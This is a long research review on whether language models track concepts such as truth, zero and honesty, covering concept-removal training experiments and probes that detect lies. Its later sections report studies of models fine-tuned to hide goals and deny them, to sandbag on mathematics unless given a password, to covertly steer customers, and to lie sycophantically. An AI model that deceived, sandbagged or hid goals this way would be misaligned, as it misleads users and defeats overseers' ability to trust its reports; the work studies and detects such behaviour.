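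Negation provides a sharper test, because it separates truth from a match between subject and attribute. "The capital of France is not Paris" contains a matching pair but is false. A state that encoded only the match would rank false negated sentences above true ones, which may be why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on them. In Vicidomini's tests, a direction derived from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative sentences but only 0.08 on negated ones. A direction derived from both kinds reached 0.95 on the negated sentences. The model's activations therefore contain something closer to truth than a match, although a probe trained only on affirmative sentences will miss it. The toy network has no symbol for "not", so it cannot be tested this way.

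Training may also favour consistency over truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest main model (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and all the possible errors. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would have given it 50%. The preference disappeared, with the figure at 49%, when all the errors on a type of problem followed one false rule. But another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, left the correct solution slightly ahead, so consistency is not the only factor.

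The falsehoods in Ravfogel and colleagues' data are random, which makes truth unusually easy to pick out. Suppose instead that half of all documents consistently gave France's capital as Paris and half as Lyon, with similar disagreements about other countries. A model could still predict better by tracking which version a document followed, but nothing in the text would show which version was true.

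For detecting dishonesty, a state that registers agreement with memory may be more useful than one that registers truth. A person who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying, because lying means saying what one believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. A lie detector therefore needs to compare an answer with what the speaker believes. The small transformer only compares text it receives with its memory, and it makes no assertions of its own that could be honest or dishonest.

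## Models trained on data from which a concept was removed

Researchers can try to make a language model that lacks a concept by removing the concept from its training text. They then compare this model with one trained on the full text. If the model trained on the filtered text still handles cases that call for the concept, it did not learn to do so from direct examples.

The main weakness of this design is leakage. Related text usually stays in the training data, and a model may learn from it much of what the researchers meant to withhold. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the phrase "let alone", as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid". The phrase normally needs a negative, so "I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate" is wrong. Small models trained on about 100 million words, in which the phrase occurs fewer than 300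 times, followed this rule in 98.6% of test items, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers removed every sentence containing "let alone" or a similar phrase, such as "much less", newly trained models still scored 91.9%.

The models must have learned most of the rule from other sentences, but it is hard to say which. When the researchers removed every sentence containing "let" or "alone", scores on two other rules of grammar fell below 10%. However, a model can hardly apply rules about a word that never appeared in its training data. None of the models learned what "let alone" means, even from unfiltered text. After "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", they did not favour the continuation in which the black pair costs more.

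A stricter filter lets through less text about the removed concept, but it also removes more unrelated text, so a model's failure to track the concept may have other causes. Filters also work on words, so they can miss text that contains many cases of a distinction without naming it. This is an advantage when testing whether models track unnamed distinctions, and stories in which people lie but nobody uses the word "lie" would be ideal training material.

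### Zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model could work out zero on its own. They took OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web text used to train OpenAI's early model GPT-2, and turned numerals below one million into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". They then dropped any text that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", which left about 45% of the documents. They trained a model of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on this text, and then on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which 0 was never a term or the whole answer.

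The filter left some zeros in the training data. It kept number words, presumably including "zero", and dates and times in common formats. The sums also contained the numeral, because Zeng and colleagues kept answers such as 10 and 20 and the model wrote each digit separately. The digit 0 made up 2.5% of the symbols in the answers, but the model never saw it used as a number in its own right. Babylonian scribes similarly had a sign for an empty place, which distinguished 3601 from 61 in their base-60 system, but did not treat it as a number.

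None of the models learned to treat 0 as a number, whether they were trained on filtered text, unfiltered text or no text. Over 50,000 training steps, their accuracy on ordinary sums levelled off, while their accuracy on sums with 0 showed no sign of improving. In one run the researchers analysed, when the correct answer was 0, 59% of the model's wrong answers were −1. When 0 was one of the terms, about three-quarters of the wrong answers were what the model would have got by reading 0 as 4 or 5, such as 20 or 21 for 0 + 9 + 7.

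Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other digits held out in turn. The results were mixed, although they write in their introduction that models have no trouble with other digits. The models did best with 4, 5 and 6, while 0, 1 and 9 were among the hardest. In base 8 the hardest were 0, 1 and 7. The researchers suggest that the models interpolate. The vector for a held-out 5 ended up close to the vectors for several other digits. If the models do interpolate, 0 is hard mainly because it is at the end of the range and has neighbours on only one side.

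The models learned zero from a modest number of examples. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums used 0 as a number, the model trained on filtered text got over 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. It needed 48.5% fewer examples on average (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%) than an identical model without language training to reach the same accuracy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that language supports this kind of learning. But they did not try pretraining on anything other than language, and lengthy pretraining on any structured data might help as much. They also leave open whether the model drew on words like "nothing".

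Two models with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, failed too. Zero had appeared many times in their original training data, so the researchers replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols and trained the models on sums written in those symbols. The models presumably already had whatever grasp of zero can be learned from ordinary text. The experiment therefore seems to measure, at least in part, how hard it is to attach a value to an unfamiliar symbol, and a model can fail it without lacking the concept of zero.

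The results are weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and often write out their reasoning before answering. Zeng and colleagues' models had to answer at once, without the written steps in which someone could notice that 3 − 3 must have an answer and that one symbol has no value yet.

### Replies to check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, had more success with chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must make a move that ends the attack. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions.

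In one version, the researchers left the replies to check in the games but removed them from the training loss:

L = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the move xₜ after the earlier moves, mₜ is 0 if the player to move is in check and 1 otherwise, and M is the number of moves for which mₜ is 1. Replies to check remain in the model's input, but it is never trained to predict them. Since the model might still learn from them, the researchers also trained models only on games without checks.

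The researchers then showed these models the first check in unseen games. In 65% to 68% of games, the models gave the move actually played the highest probability of any legal reply, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

This measure ignores illegal moves, so a model that did not account for check could still score well by favouring moves that are good in general. A model whose training loss excluded replies to check put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

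A stricter test used pairs of positions and compared the same two moves in each. One move was legal only in the first position, and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the rest of the board would rank the moves the same way in both positions, so it would never get a pair right. The models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Fully trained models did so in 93% to 97% of pairs. The models that had never seen a check had therefore learned a good deal about escaping it, but well short of the whole rule.

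The models probably learned the skill from related positions. A player may never move the king to a square that an enemy piece attacks, or expose it by moving another piece, and this rule affects ordinary positions too. When Marosi and Antal also excluded from the loss positions where a player could have exposed the king by moving another piece, the estimated contribution of the other data to the skill fell by 63%. Excluding a random 29% of positions reduced it by 33%, and excluding a random 16% reduced it by 19%.

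The researchers also examined the activations of models trained without the replies to check, and found a small part that linked attacks on a square to the probability of moving the king there. Replacing that part with its average value removed 50% to 64% of the effect of an attack on that probability. These models therefore track whether a square is under attack, although they have no words.

However, these models do not seem to have a single concept of escaping check. Marosi and Antal took one model whose training data contained no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by knights, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal moves in such positions rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal moves fell from 39% to 35%. Training on blocks raised that figure to 89%, so the model could learn to block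 but had not learned to do so from the replies to knight checks.

### How much the other data contributes

Marosi and Antal also measured what happens when a model trains on only a fraction f of a skill's examples. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. For chess, the odds of a legal escape over a move that leaves the king under attack followed a simple rule:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

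If the odds are 50 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 1 with none, keeping a tenth of the examples would give odds of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1, or 5.9 to 1. The rule predicted the chess results closely without any fitted parameters, but it was much less accurate for most of the other skills tested. As the chess models improved, they fell further behind on the withheld skill, because the contribution of the other data dropped from about 15% to about 1.5% of what the skill's own examples would have added.

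They also caught up faster. Once the researchers included replies to check in the loss again, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model needs to reach the same standard. Counting some preparatory training without those replies raises the figure to between 3% and 7.5%.

General skill at learning might explain this, so the researchers made a control rule. They scrambled the moves in a fixed way, so that each correct reply to check became an arbitrary different move. New models learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast. The models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Most of what they had learned was therefore specific to chess.

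The pattern also appeared in larger models. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text from which they had removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After the researchers restored the missing text, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, similarly found that removing medical text held larger models back more, but that these models needed a smaller share of data to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by contrast, models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Marosi and Antal point out that this amount equals only 0.055% of the models'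 original training data.

### Why the models found one and not the other

The chess models only had to use familiar moves in a new situation, because every legal reply to check is an ordinary move in some other position. The arithmetic models had to use a symbol in a new role, by starting an answer with 0. None of the 10,000 answers they trained on began that way, so they had in effect learned never to do it.

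Other results from Marosi and Antal support this explanation. They trained models on molecules written as strings, in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. Models that had received no training signal for the closing digits gave the right digit a probability of 0.04% and usually added another atom instead. Two training steps after the researchers restored the signal, the probability was 36%. Like the arithmetic models, these had plenty of relevant training but did not produce the missing output until they had examples of it.

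The tasks were also scored differently. An arithmetic answer had to be exactly right, whereas the main chess measure considered only legal moves, and a random guess would score 30% on it. On a stricter measure, how much probability they gave to illegal moves, the chess models did badly too.

### Fodor and Carey on new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept they do not already have, and gave a short version of the argument at a symposium recorded in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005). On his account, learning a concept means forming and confirming a hypothesis about it. To form the hypothesis that "0" stands for the number that leaves others unchanged when added, a learner has to be able to think about that number, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. He concluded that learning cannot take a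 system from weaker concepts to stronger ones, although the psychologist Jean Piaget believed this happens in childhood. Fodor allowed that a creature might acquire a concept by some process other than learning, so he did not conclude that all concepts are innate.

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, rejects the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. People memorise phone numbers, and animals avoid a food that once made them ill, without choosing between hypotheses. Carey also denies that every new concept must be logically constructed from old ones. A learner can start with placeholder words, learn how they relate to one another, and give them meaning later.

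*Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarises the main example, which is counting. Young children learn the first few number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They gradually connect the words "one" through "four" with collections of the right size, which they can recognise without counting. Then they notice that each next word goes with one more object, and they extend this to the rest of the list. By the end they have a concept of number that they could not have defined at the start.

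Georges Rey objects that the final step is an induction, and that the first four numbers fit many rules besides "add one each time", so something in the child must already favour the right one. Carey answers that an account of how a concept arises need not justify induction. Rey also distinguishes having a concept from being able to use it now, and suggests that placeholders only bring out concepts the child already had. Carey considers this sense of "having" empty, because it credits a baby with every concept it could ever come to use. The same reply works for networks, since the arithmetic model's design allowed it to compute sums with zero before training, but that is a poor reason to say it had the concept of zero.

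Zeng and colleagues' results are compatible with Carey's theory but are weak evidence for it. The 0 in "10" was literally a placeholder, but it was not enough on its own for the model to acquire zero. Language training reduced the number of examples the model needed. Carey's theory would predict this, but so would many others. The results also don't refute Fodor, who could say that the network acquired zero by adjusting its weights and did not learn it in his sense.

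The chess models treat attacked squares differently from safe ones, and there is little reason to suppose that they think about either. This counts against another claim Fodor made at the symposium, that nobody can sort things they are unable to think about. If that were true, tracking a distinction would require a concept of it. A defender of Fodor could reserve the word "sort" for deliberate classification, but the claim would then no longer rule out tracking without a concept.

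### Removing talk of deception or AI misbehaviour

No published study appears to have removed discussion of honesty or deception in general from a model's training text. *Building safer AI from the ground up* proposes removing or rewriting content that shows deception or power-seeking, but it is a research plan.

In the closest experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter that dropped about 9% of the text, including most discussion of AI. The filter dropped any document that contained a term like "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or both a word such as "robot" and a negative word such as "deceives". The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, some of which involved deception.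 On one set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

Training text about AI thus seems to affect how models act when playing an AI. However, the unfiltered model's 45% was close to the 50% that random choice would give, and the researchers trained only one model of each type. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data had a larger effect than filtering, reducing the 45% to 9%.

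The experiment does not show what a model would do without the concept of deception. A novel about a human liar would normally pass the filter, so the filtered training data still contained plenty of examples of dishonesty and words for it. Tice and colleagues measured only the models' choices, but they released the models, so other researchers could check whether the model trained on filtered data still has an internal state that separates honest from dishonest answers.

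*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from toxic language. The researchers trained one model on cleaned web text and another on the same text plus a large amount from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Linear probes for toxicity were more accurate on the second model, but only by about one percentage point on average. Of the 50 words closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan and about 6 in the other. Removing most of the toxic text therefore made toxicity only slightly harder to detect with a probe, but weakened its link to toxic words. The cleaned text still contained a little toxic language, so the concept was not completely removed.

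Other researchers try to remove deception after training. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that some methods eliminate almost all of a deceptive behaviour, but that the model then acts as if the situation that prompted the deception were absent. Such a model has also learned about deception before the removal, so the behaviour may be easier to restore. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

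Changing the training loss might suit honesty better than filtering the data. Researchers could leave every lie in the training text but stop training the model to predict words such as "honest", "lie" and "deceive". Those words would still appear in the model's input, so they would not be meaningless to it, but it would get no direct practice in using them. If probes could still separate its honest answers from its dishonest ones, and steering along the same direction changed how honestly it answered, then tracking honesty would not depend on practice in using those words.

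## Honest and dishonest answers inside chat models

Chat models have the word "honest", but an internal state that varies with how honest their answers are may not group those answers the way the word does. To test this, researchers need examples of lies and a rule for identifying them.

### What counts as a lie

In most of these studies, a lie is a statement that a model makes but otherwise treats as false. A model is lying if it names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked a neutral question but Sydney when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead someone, whereas a model that always names Sydney is mistaken.

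Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this idea into a procedure. They collected 1,500 prompts that put pressure on a model to say something false, for example by making it a campaign worker who has to win over a voter. They also asked the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions if the fact had a yes-or-no answer. They counted an answer under pressure as a lie only if the neutral answers were consistent and it contradicted them. Among 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more, so the procedure measures something other than knowledge.

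Definitions of lying differ in what they require of the model's state of mind. Ren and colleagues require an intention to mislead, which they try to build into the prompts but do not test for separately. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a comparison from Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) do not require the model to intend to mislead or to register the falsehood while writing it. If a model generally knows a fact but gets confused and states the opposite, they count that as a lie. This definition lets researchers label lies from behaviour alone, but some of those lies may leave no trace inside the model for a probe to detect.

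An internal state that tracks lying should also differ between lies and honest mistakes. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports such a difference in small models. For each answer, Nyoma measured how much of the model's activations fell outside the eight main directions of variation. In Phi-3-mini, all 34 lies scored higher than every honest answer and every mistake. This is weak evidence because the lies came from instructions to stay in character in a story, so the score may reflect role-play rather than lying. In the smallest chat model Nyoma tested, mistakes also scored higher than honest answers.

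### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a single internal distinction covers different kinds of truth and different kinds of lie. Their main experiments used the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, with true and false claims of five kinds:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as that Paris is the capital of France
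- logical, such as that 99 is less than 100
- fictional, such as that Peter Pan can fly
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong

Each kind had about 1,200 claims, except the ethical kind, which had 4,000. The researchers made the false versions by adding "not" to some claims and changing a number or a name in others, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting "not".

They also collected sycophantic lies. The model first answered multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then saw the same questions from a user who listed impressive credentials and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its own answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same user, who this time favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe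 cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

In the last set, called "expectation-inverted", the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. This is an odd use of the word, because a true statement that the model believes is not a lie on the usual definition, whatever the user expects. The set is useful mainly for testing whether probes track literal truth or the user's request.

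When Ying and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on the same kind of case, its AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. But on sycophantic and expectation-inverted cases, their AUROC fell to about 0.55, close to guessing.

Because the labels are reversed in the expectation-inverted cases, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The observed score, near the middle, fits neither, so the request to pretend seems to disrupt whatever the truth probes measure.

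Yet a single probe trained on all the sets did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. Llama may have one distinction between honest and dishonest answers, which probes trained on a single set recover badly. It may instead have several partly overlapping distinctions, some without names. Or the probes may respond to how an answer is worded.

### One distinction that probes recover badly

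A probe can miss a general distinction if it is trained on a narrow set of examples, since it may learn any feature that separates them, or if it is trained on the wrong layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of a smaller Llama model on simple claims about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 sorted negated claims almost exactly the wrong way round, while those from the middle layers sorted both types correctly. The failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported may therefore come partly from reading activations at layers too early to represent the meaning of the whole sentence.

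The same can happen with lies. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four open models. In its hardest setting, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's standard probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of only 0.12 on these lies. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40, the middle of the network, and it scored 0.936. However, although this probe generally ranked the lies above the honest answers in the same setting, it flagged none of the 139 lies at a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

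More varied training data also helps. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 153,000 conversations from 28 sources. In the dishonest conversations, the model contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier, so anyone reading the text could spot the falsehood. The probes were then tested on lies that no reader could identify from the text alone. In one test, similar to Ying and colleagues' test of sycophantic lying, a hint about the answer key led models to abandon an answer they had given ten times out of ten. The best probes scored nearly perfectly on the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. In another test, models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

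These results favour a general distinction, but they leave open when it appears. The probes often use activations from after a follow-up question, such as whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. Answering that question calls for comparing the earlier answer with the model's own knowledge. On the larger Qwen models, the probability the model assigned to admitting the switch was about as good a detector as the probe. The state the probes detect may therefore arise only after the follow-up question, and not be present when the model gives the false answer.

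The success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe is weaker evidence for a single distinction than it seems. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 1 for true claims about geography and −1 for false ones, and is always 0 when the network answers a user who wants agreement. The second is 1 for frank answers to such users and −1 for flattering ones, and is always 0 for geography. A probe trained on either kind of case gives every case of the other kind the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe that adds the two activations sorts both kinds perfectly, even though the network has no state that covers both kinds of dishonesty and the general distinction exists only in the probe.

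### Several distinctions that overlap

Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific directions coexist. They trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the directions shared by all or several domains, they could still train probes that worked within one domain but did little better than chance in the others.

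Some directions fell in between. When the researchers erased everything that predicted one kind of truth, the probes for the remaining kinds transferred to some domains and failed on others. They also extracted directions common to definitional, empirical and fictional claims. English has no word for what facts about triangles, water and Peter Pan share with each other but not with every other kind of truth. If the model relies on that grouping, it is tracking an unnamed distinction.

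The researchers also compared the directions of the probes themselves. They used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. If the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second 0.01, the Mahalanobis version is 0.995. The weights differ only on the second activation, which hardly varies, so the probes will rank almost all cases the same way.

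This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But this is close to a restatement of transfer, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that domain and is nearly perfect, its scores closely follow the correct labels, so a high correlation means the other probe follows the labels too. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point. In their own data, the weighted measure accounted for 67% of the variation and the ordinary one for 41%.

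Steering gives better evidence about what the model uses. Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

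One would expect this if the general direction, like the joint probe in the example, is a sum that the model does not use as a unit. But the test suits directions that come from factual claims, and the direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The effects were also small and came from making the wrong answer less likely, while the probability of the right answer hardly changed. The experiment did not test whether either kind of direction makes a model lie less.

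Training a model as an assistant seems to make it represent some of these distinctions more separately. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions it was 0.62 and 0.59. In two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when the researchers restricted the probes' weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help to explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but they showed only a correlation. Developers also teach models to be honest during this stage of training, yet it seems to move sycophantic lies further from other forms of dishonesty, which is evidence against a chat model's internal distinction matching the word "dishonest".

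Two other findings suggest that models track several distinctions between honest and dishonest answers, not just one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. Wang and colleagues found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to correct answers in multiple-choice questions. They used it to detect lies perfectly in a setting where Claude picks the wrong option because the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose. The feature can be described in plain English, but it responds to multiple-choice answers and would not help detect a lie about the model's own goals.

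### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

Besides their results on negation, Levinstein and Herrmann raise a conceptual objection to truth probes. In any set of sentences that people can label as true or false, the true ones tend to share many other properties, such as being widely believed. A probe could sort every sentence correctly by tracking one of these properties, so its accuracy cannot show that it has found what the model believes, and more data of the same type does not help. As in the earlier example of flattery, researchers have to think of a rival property before they can test for it.

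Wording is one property that researchers can separate from honesty. Al Zami and colleagues did this with the setting in Liars' Bench where models deny knowing dangerous answers. Llama denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies there, whereas most of its honest answers claimed to know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, separates the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe with a similar score may have learned only to detect these denials.

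Al Zami and colleagues tested a method that needs no labelled lies. A model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The persona direction is the average activation for the deceptive characters minus the average for the honest ones. The researchers started with eight deceptive and seven honest characters from earlier work by Mahadik and Skapars, then added four who pretend not to know something and six honest ones, some ignorant and some well informed. With the full set, the direction had an average AUROC of 0.899 over five settings on Llama, compared with 0.778 for a standard probe at the same layer. But when they added random characters to random starting groups, about one attempt in six improved the average as much as the chosen additions had.

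The direction built from the ten new characters mainly detected denials of knowledge, whether or not they were lies. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. The researchers therefore kept only the replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true.

Random directions can pick up differences between the questions, so the researchers compared each direction with 1,000 random ones. When the wording was the same, the middle 95% of the random scores extended up to 0.733. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than a high-scoring random direction.

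Al Zami and colleagues then tried to tell from Llama's activations whether it could answer a question. They had the AI model Claude Opus write 60 general questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial, in two wordings, after every question. The knowledge direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. The wording of the replies cannot contribute to this direction because it is identical for both sets.

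The table gives the AUROC of each method on replies with the same or nearly the same wording. A direction beats the random ones only if its AUROC exceeds the value in the last column.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
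| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction works on Llama and Mistral. On Qwen its margin is smaller than the uncertainty in its score, and on Gemma there were only 34 lies to test. The evidence against persona directions is also mixed, since one of them beat the random directions on Mistral.

Even the good results might reflect differences in topic or difficulty between the dangerous questions a model can answer and those it cannot. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on a version of Llama trained to hide the user's gender, against a random limit of 0.824, and 0.440 on the corresponding version of Mistral. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well as the knowledge direction on Llama's identical denials.

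Even if the direction does track whether the model knows the answer, it is not a direction for dishonesty, because the model also knows the answer when it honestly says so. A reply about one's own knowledge is dishonest if the speaker knows the answer and denies it, or doesn't know it and claims to. As with the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT, no weighted sum of "knows the answer" and "denies knowing it" can separate honest from dishonest replies in all four combinations. A linear probe can therefore find dishonesty about knowledge in general only if the model itself computes the mismatch between what it knows and what it says it knows. The knowledge direction can separate honest from dishonest replies in this test only because every reply is a denial.

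Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence that some models do register the mismatch. Earlier, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had found in *Did you lie?* that probes detected instructed lies better in more capable models, but did much worse on lies that a model was trained to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues used versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared two versions that denied the same goal in the same way, only one of which had the goal. Their probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although it had not been trained on lies about hidden goals.

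They also tested eight fine-tuned versions separately, comparing each one's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it lacked. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.997 for seven versions and 0.63 for the eighth, which was trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this version may not register having the goal unless it sees an example of its own behaviour.

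The probes detect a difference between identical denials, so wording cannot be the whole explanation for what they detect. However, neither comparison is perfect, because the first is between two networks with different weights and the second is between denials of different goals. The probe was also a small transformer that reads many layers and words at once, so it may compute the mismatch itself from separate traces of the goal and the denial. The same doubt arose about the nonlinear probes for Othello-GPT.

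Another of the eight versions shows that the probe's results can depend heavily on the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this version to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free customers, even though the network and the goal they asked about were the same. The researchers suggest that the character who serves free customers may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal.

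### The word "honest" and the model's own verdict

If a model's use of the word "honest" is connected with an internal distinction, then asking for honesty should change its answers in many situations. Wang and colleagues tested this in five settings. Two were the multiple-choice questions and prompts from MASK. The other three each used a different model: one that denies following a coded instruction, one that hides a trained goal, and one that does badly at mathematics unless it sees a password. Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average.

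The researchers then fine-tuned the models on invented conversations in which an assistant confesses to harmful instructions or to earlier lies. The average rose to 52%, and to 65% when they also used prompts that called for an "honest-only" mode. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had a clearly smaller effect. None of the confessions were about passwords or coded instructions, so something must connect honesty in one setting with honesty in the others. The connection is loose, though, since the model with the hidden goal reached only 36% after honesty fine-tuning.

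The models could also recognise many of their lies. Wang and colleagues showed each model a transcript of its own answer and asked whether it contained a false statement. The average AUROC was 0.82, rising to 0.88 after honesty training. Linear probes did less well. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that scored 0.96 on a new set of lies. With nearly the same set-up, Wang and colleagues got 0.70 on Claude Haiku 3.5, and at best 0.82 after they changed which words the probe read. They stopped work on probes after poor results with the hidden goal, and suggest that honesty may be harder to probe than other concepts.

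Other comparisons also favour asking the model. In Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, the winner of the category for methods that read activations had the suspect model judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' combination of persona and knowledge directions would have come 16th out of 30 on the eight datasets they could use. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked whether it had just lied, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time.

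This does not settle whether the models register a lie as they tell it. A model that sees its earlier answer can work out the question again and compare the two answers, as it could with an answer written by someone else. Wang and colleagues asked the models only about factual accuracy and did not say who had written the transcript. Telling the models that they had written it themselves did not improve the results.

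Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave several models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, such as a pay rise that depends on hiding that a colleague did the work. When the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled another answer or added random noise to the activations, recommendations to deceive flipped much more often than recommendations to be honest. They take this to mean that honest answers occupy a larger region of the space of activations. But the models recommended honesty about 80% of the time, and any disturbance tends to turn rare answers into common ones, which could also explain the result. The models were also giving advice about deception, not lying themselves. Wang and colleagues added noise to models that do lie, and this generally did not make them more honest, except for the model with the password.

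Steering would test more directly whether a model's judgement of its own answers depends on an internal state. Wang and colleagues came close to such a test. They took the difference in activations between a confession and a denial, added it to the model, and asked the model to pick out its own lies. Steering towards confession made the models worse at this, with average AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.54. The vector came from a single pair of examples, however, so a better one might not have lowered the score.

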